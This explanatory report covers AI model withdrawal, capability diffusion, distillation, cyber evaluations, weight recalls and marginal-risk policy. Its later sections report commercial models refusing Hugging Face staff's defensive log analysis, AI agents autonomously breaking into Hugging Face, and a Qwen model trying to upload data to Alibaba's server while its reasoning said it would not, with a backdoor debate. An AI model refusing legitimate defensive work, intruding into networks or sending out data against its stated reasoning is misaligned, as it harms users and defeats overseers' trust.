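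The best evidence on later use comes from Ramp, a payments company that tracks spending by about 70,000 American firms. According to its figures, as relayed in 24tv.ua's *Пользователи массово отказываются от лучших продуктов Anthropic в пользу дешевых аналогов*, spending on Fable 5 rose quickly and then levelled off at 11 per cent of what these firms spent on Anthropic's tools. Firms kept Fable 5 for their hardest tasks and gave routine work to older Claude models or Chinese open-weight ones. They also adopted it more slowly than they had Anthropic's earlier flagship models.

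The 11 per cent does not measure the share of users who came back, because Fable 5 had been on sale too briefly before the shutdown to have a settled level of use to return to. Its price and a strong new competitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, could explain the slow adoption even if the suspension did no lasting damage. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, emphasised that OpenAI's model had turned out very well and that Fable 5 had fallen short of expectations.

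### The move to Chinese models began earlier

American firms were moving to Chinese models months before the suspension. *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token* (Park, 2026) reports CNBC's finding that Chinese models had handled at least 30 per cent of these firms' OpenRouter tokens in every week since 8 February, compared with an average of 11 per cent over the preceding twelve months. Price is the most likely reason, since DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and GPT-5.5 cost $5.

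The share kept rising in July. CNBC's figures peaked at 46 per cent, while Fortune (2026) gives 58 per cent by the middle of the month. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites an estimate of 63 per cent for the first week of July. That is hard to reconcile with CNBC's peak, so the sources are probably counting different things. The July increase is also hard to attribute to the suspension, because Fable 5 was available again by then.

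The suspension had little visible effect on the Chinese models' combined share of traffic, which should have jumped in the second half of June if many people had switched to them. In the table above, the five Chinese vendors together had about 67 per cent of the traffic in the week before Fable 5's release and 66 per cent in the last week of June. The table's faults could hide a small shift, but GLM-5.2 seems to have taken much of its traffic from other Chinese models.

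All of this describes OpenRouter's customers, who aren't typical. They don't include people who only use ChatGPT or another company's own app, or firms that only buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Fradkin says that programming and role-playing applications account for a disproportionate share of OpenRouter's traffic, and Demirer and colleagues describe its customers as mostly young companies that build apps. These customers have also chosen a service designed to make switching easy, so the diversion ratio is probably higher among them than among large firms with long contracts.

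Ramp's spending records show a much smaller shift. Fortune (2026) reports in a second article that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominate AI spending by American businesses. The share of AI-buying firms that paid for platforms offering open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July. Spending data give less weight to cheap models than token counts do. Even so, most firms that lost a Claude model would probably not have switched to a Chinese one.

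### OpenAI and Cursor

A provider can also withdraw its models from one customer while everyone else keeps them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end access for Cursor, a popular AI programming tool, after SpaceX bought the company behind it. OpenAI proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, which was still in the future as of early October.

Unlike Fable 5's users, Cursor's users will be able to either stay with Cursor and use another developer's model, or keep OpenAI's models and move to a different programming tool. If they switch tools, use of OpenAI's models would hardly fall. OpenRouter's rankings are unlikely to show which they choose, or how much traffic is involved, because Cursor, according to Fradkin, either doesn't use the service or doesn't disclose that it does. The figures would have to come from Cursor or OpenAI.

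## How long does a capability stay with one provider?

While only one provider has a capability, withdrawing that provider's model also withdraws the capability. How long this lasts depends on the diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in one model and its appearance in others.

### The falling cost of training

Capabilities would spread even if nobody copied anybody, because training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a short formula. A developer invests $i$ dollars in training a model. A function $f_h$ turns the money into computing operations, and a function $f_a$ turns the operations into performance $p$, such as accuracy on a test:

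$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

A capability appears once performance passes some level. Both functions improve over time, because chips get cheaper and better algorithms need fewer operations. Writing $f_c$ for the two functions together and $t$ for the year gives

$$f_c^{t+1}(i) > f_c^{t}(i)$$

The same money buys more performance each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. The access effect follows from it. Suppose a capability requires performance $p^*$, which costs a developer $i^*$ to reach this year. Next year $i^*$ would buy more than $p^*$, so the capability would cost less, and some developers who couldn't afford it before could do so.

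As an example, take a training run that costs $1 billion. Assume that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to a third each year. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years, which is a factor of √2, or roughly 1.4, per year. After $t$ years the cost in millions of dollars is then

$$\frac{1000}{(3 \times \sqrt{2})^{t}}$$

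This comes to 236 after one year, 56 after two and 13 after three. The threefold rate is an assumption, so the table also shows results for the slower rates in Pilz and colleagues' examples.

| Basis for the rate | Yearly fall in cost | Cost after 1, 2 and 3 years (million dollars) | When a rival with 100 million dollars can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold gain from algorithms, plus cheaper chips | 4.2 times | 236, 56, 13 | 19 months |
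| An image classifier that cost $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021 | 3.8 times | 266, 71, 19 | 21 months |
| Image-recognition algorithms that needed half the operations every nine months, plus cheaper chips | 3.6 times | 281, 79, 22 | 22 months |
| A company's claim to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its price after two years | 3.2 times | 316, 100, 32 | 24 months |

At these rates, a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget would take between a year and a half and two years to match the leader's capability. The rates all come from models smaller than today's, so the real figure could be quite different.

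By the time a rival catches up, the leader can usually do something new, because the performance effect helps the leader too. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence in July 2026. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth as American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A leader may therefore always have some capability that no rival offers, but it may not keep any particular capability to itself for long.

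Other developers can catch up with the leader when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer gains almost nothing by spending more on the problem. Finding easy software flaws may have reached a similar point, since many models could find the flaws in Amazon's report on Fable 5.

Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that every developer's budget stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from better chips and algorithms, and that each can use only the models it has trained itself. They then relax these assumptions. Leading developers have raised their spending faster than others and kept their best methods secret, which lengthens the lag before others gain a capability. Hosted access, published weights and theft shorten the lag by letting others use models they did not train.

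### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lags researchers have measured are much shorter than 19 months. Most are between the best closed models and open-weight ones. Researchers usually take an open model's score on a benchmark (a standard test) and find the first closed model that reached that score. The lag is the time between the two releases.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, works this out for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. It scored 51 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5 was already at 60. The lag of 3.4 months describes a capability that had finished spreading, and it can't tell anyone how long Fable 5's extra nine points would stay out of reach.

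The most cited general estimate of how far open models lag the best closed models is four months. It comes from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), which averages the gap since January 2026 on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. The group's October 2025 estimate was three months.

The four-month figure depends on how one handles uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5 scored 150.0, and nearly six months later, in January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2. Kimi K2.5 still hadn't caught up by that score, but its margin of error runs from about 145 to 155, so it may have been as good as GPT-5 or better. Edwards and Emberson allow for this by recalculating the scores many times from resampled data. If they use only each model's central score, the average gap grows to six months.

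It's also unclear whether the gap is closing. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) drew a straight line through the lags on the Artificial Analysis index, which reached zero on that date. He didn't take the forecast seriously, because when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was flat at just under five months. In a new measurement published on 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Moonshot's latest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

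### Why benchmark scores can understate the lag

Developers may train on a public benchmark's questions, by accident or on purpose, and they choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the same model in April 2026 and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

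CAISI's method comes from school examinations. It gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ solves task } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then compares each model's ability with those of earlier American models. Because the method accounts for task difficulty, it can fairly compare models that didn't all attempt the same tasks, which a plain average of test scores can't do.

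The gap appeared mainly on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro got 90 per cent and Opus 4.6 got 91. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro got 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 got 60. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

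Håvard Tveit Ihle's *How far behind are open models*, from May 2026, found the same pattern when comparing public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The software vendor Kimchi summarises the result as open models lagging by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. When Kimi K3 came out in July, it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Kimi K3 did much worse in government tests of its hacking skills the same month.

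The private figures may overstate the gap, as Ihle acknowledges. People who run private benchmarks often reach open models through outside hosting companies, to keep their questions away from the developer, and some hosts may run the model badly. This concern applies less to CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself with the recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. Eight months therefore seems a better estimate for V4 Pro than two.

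### Cyber capabilities

Estimates for cyber skills tend to be somewhat longer than four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what an unfamiliar program does, with five attempts at each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and that V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier.

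AISI also gave both models a longer test, "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, which is where AISI's overall range of four to seven months comes from. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models for cyber even then. AISI treats this test as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks.

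The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so it was narrowing. AISI warns against assuming that open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Open models don't seem to have matched those jumps quickly. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry later estimated that GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August, was six to seven months behind.

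How far a capability has spread also depends on what counts as having it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests run just before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. Kimi K3 completed the attack "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed it, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. The capability had therefore reached a model that anyone would soon be able to download if one success is enough, but not if the model must succeed in most attempts.

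In a harder test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, where the attacker can run any code on the target, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these figures measure what the models can do, and an ordinary customer would get less from the American ones.

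### Rivals with similar budgets

One provider may have a capability to itself for less time than the lag of four or eight months behind the closed models, because another closed provider may match it sooner. A company with a similar budget doesn't need to wait for training to become cheaper.

Four companies reached about the same general level of capability within nine weeks in early 2026, as measured by Epoch AI's scores. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February, with scores of 155.3 and 155.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 156.6, and Meta's Muse Spark came out in early April with 155.1. These differences are well inside the margins of error.

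A combined score could hide one skill that only one company has, but some advanced cyber skills spread just as fast. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April, and GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that recent gains were not limited to one family of models. If completing that simulation is the standard, withdrawing Mythos Preview would have made the capability unavailable for a few weeks at most.

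### Methods, staff and stolen weights

Developers can also learn from one another's research, but this has become harder because leading companies now publish less. Pilz and colleagues contrast GPT-2, whose design and training OpenAI described in detail in 2019, with GPT-4, about which it disclosed almost nothing in 2023. In their view, efficiency improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies.

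Few AI researchers seem to move between the United States and China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites a study of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, of whom 87 were still at one in 2025. She adds that Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as the leading American ones and have less computing power for experiments. But the study doesn't cover moves between American companies, which probably matter more to how long a single provider keeps a capability. The number of people who move is also only a rough guide to how methods spread, since one person who knows an important method may be enough to pass it on.

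Theft would be the fastest way for a capability to spread. Pilz and colleagues expect rival companies and governments to try to steal the weights of very capable models. A thief wouldn't have to train anything, so the lag would be however long the theft took.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends another model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves the developer much of the cost of working out how to get good answers. Stanford's Alpaca was an early and cheap example.

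American officials say Chinese companies have done this on a large scale. The White House stepped up its accusations in late July 2026, less than a week after Kimi K3 came out, and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the charge that Moonshot had distilled one of Anthropic's models. On 8 September the FBI and two other security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation", according to The Korea Times. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

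Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. @IT notes that American developers complain of terms-of-service violations rather than copyright infringement, partly because it's unclear how copyright applies to AI models.

Training compute offers some indirect evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, which is eleven times as many. Yet Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. If better algorithms cut the operations needed by a factor of three each year, they would have cut them by a factor of only 1.7 in that time. Distillation could explain some of the difference, but so could an error in the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI labels speculative. Kimi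 K2.5 may also be worse than its benchmark scores suggest.

*GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* argues that distilled models do well on benchmarks and common tasks but poorly on unusual ones, so their scores make them look closer to the leading models than they are. Its author would be very surprised if Zhipu had not distilled GLM-5.2 heavily from Claude Opus, though this is a guess.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is weak at writing exploits. This is plausible, because a model that refuses to write exploits produces none for an imitator to learn from. If so, safeguards on a hosted model could slow the spread of a dangerous skill even while the model's useful skills spread quickly.

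Withdrawing a hosted model early may also keep its capability scarce for longer, because rivals can collect its answers only while they have access to it and so may have less to train on. This would work best for a model like Mythos 5, which only a small number of approved organisations could use. It would do little if the model had already answered millions of questions.

### The capabilities that spread slowly

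GPT-4 offers the best example of a capability that spread slowly. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and finds that it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4.

Cost and secrecy probably both contributed. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, compared with about $4.6 million for GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues describe it as the first training run to exceed 10²⁵ operations. Few companies could afford that in 2023, and OpenAI hadn't told them how to do it. Even so, OpenAI's lead over other closed providers was shorter than its lead over open ones. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was significantly better than GPT-4 on the same problems when it came out in March 2024, a year after GPT-4.

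The next large advance spread faster. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which worked through problems at length before answering. Four months later, DeepSeek had a capable open-weight model of the same kind, although it hadn't fully caught up with OpenAI. The advance was a new way of training and using models, so a rival could copy the idea without first matching OpenAI's whole budget.

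Some narrower skills have also taken longer than the general average to reach open models. Open models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and no open-weight model that AISI and CAISI reported on in July 2026 could write the most serious Chrome exploits. But "the most cyber-capable models" could write them, so more than one model already had that skill. These skills were scarce, but they were not limited to a single provider.

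The lag behind closed models may now be growing. Tom's Hardware reported in late November 2026 that it could reach nine months for Chinese models, as the United States restricted their developers' access to rented chips and American companies made distillation harder. Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and developers increasingly hide their models' intermediate reasoning, which is valuable for training imitators. Raschka's figure of 93 days, published about a week after the Tom's Hardware report, doesn't show this growth yet, but it measures general performance and may share the weaknesses of other benchmark scores.

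A nine-month lag would give defenders longer to prepare before a capability became available for download. It would add much less to the time one provider has the capability to itself, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have the chips and money to catch up with one another without distillation.

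## Can a model be withdrawn after its weights are published?

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can delete its download page and ask websites and cloud companies to remove their copies. This can keep many people from using the model, especially if it is too big for an ordinary computer, but it won't stop anyone who has a copy and the machines to run it.

### How copies spread

Developers usually publish weights on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download models. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can upload them again from another account, and these copies, called mirrors, work exactly as well as the original.

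Other people make smaller versions of published models. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits shrinks the files a lot but usually makes the model somewhat worse. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B takes up 807 GB as published. Willison reports that Unsloth, which compresses other developers' models, offers it in sizes from 462 GB down to 94.2 GB.

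People also fine-tune the model and publish the results under new names. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks open models by counting downloads and fine-tuned versions on Hugging Face, but nobody can count the copies people share privately.

Hosting companies run the model on their own servers and sell access to it. Amazon does this with Alibaba's Qwen3 and with DeepSeek-V3.1. In *Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 models now available fully managed on AWS*, Amazon promises customers that it won't share their inputs or the models' outputs with the developers.

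| Where the copy is | What the original developer can do |
|---|---|
| The developer's own download page | Delete it |
| A mirror on a public website | Ask the website to remove it, or send a copyright notice if the licence forbids sharing |
| A compressed or fine-tuned version | The same, once the developer has found it under its new name |
| A hosting company's servers | Ask the company to stop, or sue if it is breaking the licence |
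| A private computer | Very little, unless the developer can find the owner and has a legal claim |

The licence largely determines how far a developer can enforce a request to remove copies of its model. If the developer gave the model only to approved researchers, it can object to copies held by anyone else. If it chose a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the files, it can do little more than ask people to remove them.

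### Attempts at recall

Meta intended LLaMA for approved researchers, but someone leaked the weights in early 2023. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta appeared to be filing takedown requests. Meta sent one of these, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), to the code-sharing site GitHub on 20 March. It named a single project, "llama-dl", and claimed that most copies of the project infringed Meta's rights in the same way. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the original and all its copies, 403 in total. Copyright law can evidently remove hundreds of pages from one website at once, but the notice did not affect weights that people had already saved elsewhere.

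Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it within hours. The team apologised the next day and said it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, Android Authority reports. By then, several people had reuploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

Those copies were still being downloaded in mid-2026, when Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page, a mirror of the largest version, showed 9,808 downloads in a month. OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page still listed the model in October 2026, at $0.62 per million tokens. The mirror gives the licence as Apache 2.0, so Microsoft probably had no strong legal claim against the mirror or OpenRouter.

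The hosting company OctoAI kept serving the model and had a testing firm run the missing toxicity test. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports a score of 98 out of 100 for avoiding toxic output. Mixtral-8x22B, the public model Microsoft had fine-tuned to make WizardLM-2, scored 89. OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2, so it had an interest in a good result. But if the scores are right, Microsoft had recalled a model that was less toxic than the freely available model it was built from.

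Runway, the company that created the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face in late August 2024. Stanford University had identified it as the most popular model for making explicit images, and David Thiel, a researcher there, had called for the withdrawal of models that could still produce child abuse imagery. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway describing the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained.

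Other users had put a mirror on the same website by 7 September. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page listed the mirror with 2.36 million downloads in November 2025. When a user complained on Hugging Face's forum that the original page no longer worked, another directed them to the mirror (aki0327, *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*).

There is no sign that Microsoft or Runway pursued the mirrors, so these two cases are weak evidence of what a determined recall could achieve. A host can remove more than a developer's own page. In 2025, after the model-sharing site Civitai deleted models that imitate real people, users uploaded them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a separate website where people could look up a deleted model by its old name, old link or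 hash (a fingerprint computed from the file). Hosts could use the same fingerprints to block exact copies, but compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its fingerprint.

Microsoft may have withdrawn another set of models in 2026. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* reports that the official pages for a family of image models disappeared and that users began sharing mirrors. It gives no reason for the removal, and little else confirms the account.

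### Machines and hosting companies

A person who has the files also needs a computer with enough memory to hold them. A model with $N$ parameters (another word for weights), stored at $b$ bits each, needs this many bytes:

$$\frac{N \times b}{8}$$

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 525 GB, before any working space. Real files can be larger. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, takes up 594 GB in a 4-bit format, according to Willison. Some of its weights are probably stored more precisely. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 GB of memory each, could just about hold it, while a typical laptop has 16 or 32 GB.

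Enthusiasts can run smaller models on their own computers. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from August 2026, has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion at a time. This makes it fast, but the computer still has to store all 125 billion, which would take 250 GB at 16 bits each. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, describes running compressed versions of 72.5 and 78.9 GB on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine. Compression therefore makes hardware less of a barrier, although a heavily compressed copy may no longer meet the threshold for a dangerous capability.

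Most people who want to use the largest open models have to rely on somebody else's servers. Moonshot's own service was very slow after it released Kimi K2 in July 2025. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* explains that when Chinese developers ran short of chips, open release let people use their models through outside hosts. Because many users depend on such hosts, hosting companies could cut them off by agreeing to drop a model.

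Suppose, to take an invented figure, that hosting companies handle 95 per cent of a model's use and all of them stop offering it. Use of that model might fall by nearly 95 per cent. This would greatly reduce harm that grows with the number of users, as it does with abusive images, but it would do much less to prevent a cyberattack by one well-equipped group, because that group's use could be part of the remaining 5 per cent.

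### What the DeepSeek bans covered

Governments have restricted DeepSeek's models mainly for their own staff. In the United States, the Pentagon's IT agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and the Commerce Department, NASA and the Navy also banned it from government devices (NDTV Profit, *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*). South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on their computers in February 2025 (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

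The early bans seem to have targeted DeepSeek's own service. The Commerce Department told staff to avoid "applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek", according to SC Media's *DeepSeek prohibited across US Commerce Department bureaus*. That instruction may not cover the same model running on an American company's servers under another name.

A later order from the US Department of Homeland Security deals with this gap. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that the department signed the order on 24 July 2026 and made it public on 19 October. The order requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any other company's products built on them. Agencies can apply for exceptions, and the order does not cover the military, the intelligence agencies or national security systems. It also does not cover privately owned computers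 or personal installations, according to TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

It is less clear whether the order covers weights that an agency has downloaded and runs itself. The order applies to products that DeepSeek developed, which would seem to include such weights. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the department also worried that the models themselves might contain malware. But most of the department's stated reasons concern data that users send to servers in China. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, asked governments in October to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models that run on government computers.

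### Why some people want models that nobody can switch off

Supporters of open weights can point to this persistence as an advantage. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, customers could no longer use it. A company that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers could keep using the model, and any version it had fine-tuned, even if Zhipu withdrew it. Customers who fine-tune a hosted model usually lose their version when the provider retires the original, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* points out.

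In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face's network. Hugging Face staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse the records of the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the staff instead used GLM-5.2, whose weights are published.

The attacking agents turned out to be OpenAI's. Willison (2026) considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. The commercial models had refused the work rather than been withdrawn, but either can leave a defender who depends on a single hosted model without one they can use.

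Outsiders can also inspect and repair a model they have downloaded. Because OctoAI had its own copy, it could commission the toxicity test that Microsoft had missed. On the Hugging Face page for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one user shared a replacement for part of the file that formats requests, so that the model would work properly with Claude Code. Users don't need Alibaba's permission to make such a repair, but it helps only those who find and apply it.

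### A possible fault in a downloaded model

On 26 October 2026, Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send data to Beijing during a security test. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads. The model instead inspected the machine it was running on and tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba server, although its written reasoning had indicated that it would not. The upload failed because the test machine had no internet connection.

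Cohere found this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions. For a service that handles 10 million actions a week, that would mean up to 100 attempts:

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 100$$

To look for the cause, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and let the model complete it. Some of the addresses it supplied belonged to Alibaba. Critics objected that Cohere was steering the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurred unprompted, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. This is a good objection to the follow-up experiment, since a model trained on thousands of network commands will complete another if given the beginning. It matters less for the original upload attempt, which Cohere says happened without such prompting.

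Cohere then published the raw records and a script for reproducing the behaviour. One previously sceptical researcher found strong evidence that the model could invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor, a hidden way to send out users' data. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* gives a more innocent explanation. If Alibaba trained the model in practice environments that routinely stored files on its own servers, the model could have learned to save files there by default.

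That explanation seems more likely than espionage, although Cohere says that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model can be sure (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Cohere competes with Qwen and sells its own models to governments, so it could benefit if customers become more wary of Chinese models. Cohere has fairly good evidence of a rare, unwanted behaviour, but very little evidence about anyone's intentions.

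The fault would be hard to repair everywhere, whatever caused it. Alibaba could train the behavior out of the model and publish a new version, but it couldn't replace the copies on private servers or the compressed and fine-tuned versions other people have made. Anthropic, by contrast, could apply its new classifier to every Fable 5 user. People who run Qwen themselves can restrict its access to the internet, but they have to hear about the problem first. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang advises companies to treat open models like any other program downloaded from the internet, but downloaded weights don't update themselves as many of those programs do.

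## Why would a developer withdraw a model when rivals offer the same capability?

Suppose a developer learns that criminals use its model to break into computers, and that four rivals sell models that are just as good at it. If the developer withdraws its model, the criminals will probably switch to a rival's. The developer would lose its customers and prevent very little crime. This is the marginal-risk argument for keeping a dangerous model on sale.

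### The marginal-risk argument

The idea of marginal risk became prominent in the debate over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that it isn't enough to show that somebody could do harm with an open model. One also has to ask what that person could already do with a closed model or a search engine. They proposed six steps:

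1. Name the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

A comparison of earlier misuse studies with these steps found that the evidence was mostly too limited to show how much risk open models added.

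Kapoor and colleagues wrote about release, but their reasoning also applies to withdrawal. If harm rises in proportion to use, withdrawing a model prevents little harm when the diversion ratio is high, meaning that most of its users switch to rival models.

Withdrawal could do harm if the rivals have weaker safeguards. If criminals made 1,000 attempts a year to misuse a model that blocks 99 per cent of them, 10 would succeed. If the developer withdrew the model and 900 of those attempts moved to a rival that blocks only 90 per cent, 90 would succeed. O'Brien and colleagues raise a related worry that a company that pulls a model early as a precaution may fall behind companies that care less about safety.

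The argument depends on the claim that rivals offer the same capability. Anthropic's comparison test supported that claim for the flaws described in Amazon's report on Fable 5, but no one could have said this about everything Mythos 5 could do. Developers also have an interest in concluding that their rivals' models are as dangerous as their own.

### The argument in company policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which sets rules for models that could cause severe harm, includes a version of this argument. OpenAI requires safeguards for models with a "High" capability, which significantly increases an existing danger, or a "Critical" one, which creates a new kind of danger. It may lower those safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones.

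Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that a rival has done this. It also has to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. The last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

The requirement to keep safeguards stricter than a rival's stops two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, since they can't both be stricter. But it also ties OpenAI's minimum to its least careful rival. If one could score safeguards out of ten, a rival's release at three would let OpenAI go down to four, and another company's release at one would let it go down to two. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because each careless release raises the existing risk and makes OpenAI's addition look smaller.

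OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. Its internal safety group considers the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient. The framework doesn't require a public announcement in that case.

The clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it, according to Fortune (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. It's unclear whether the new version will keep the clause.

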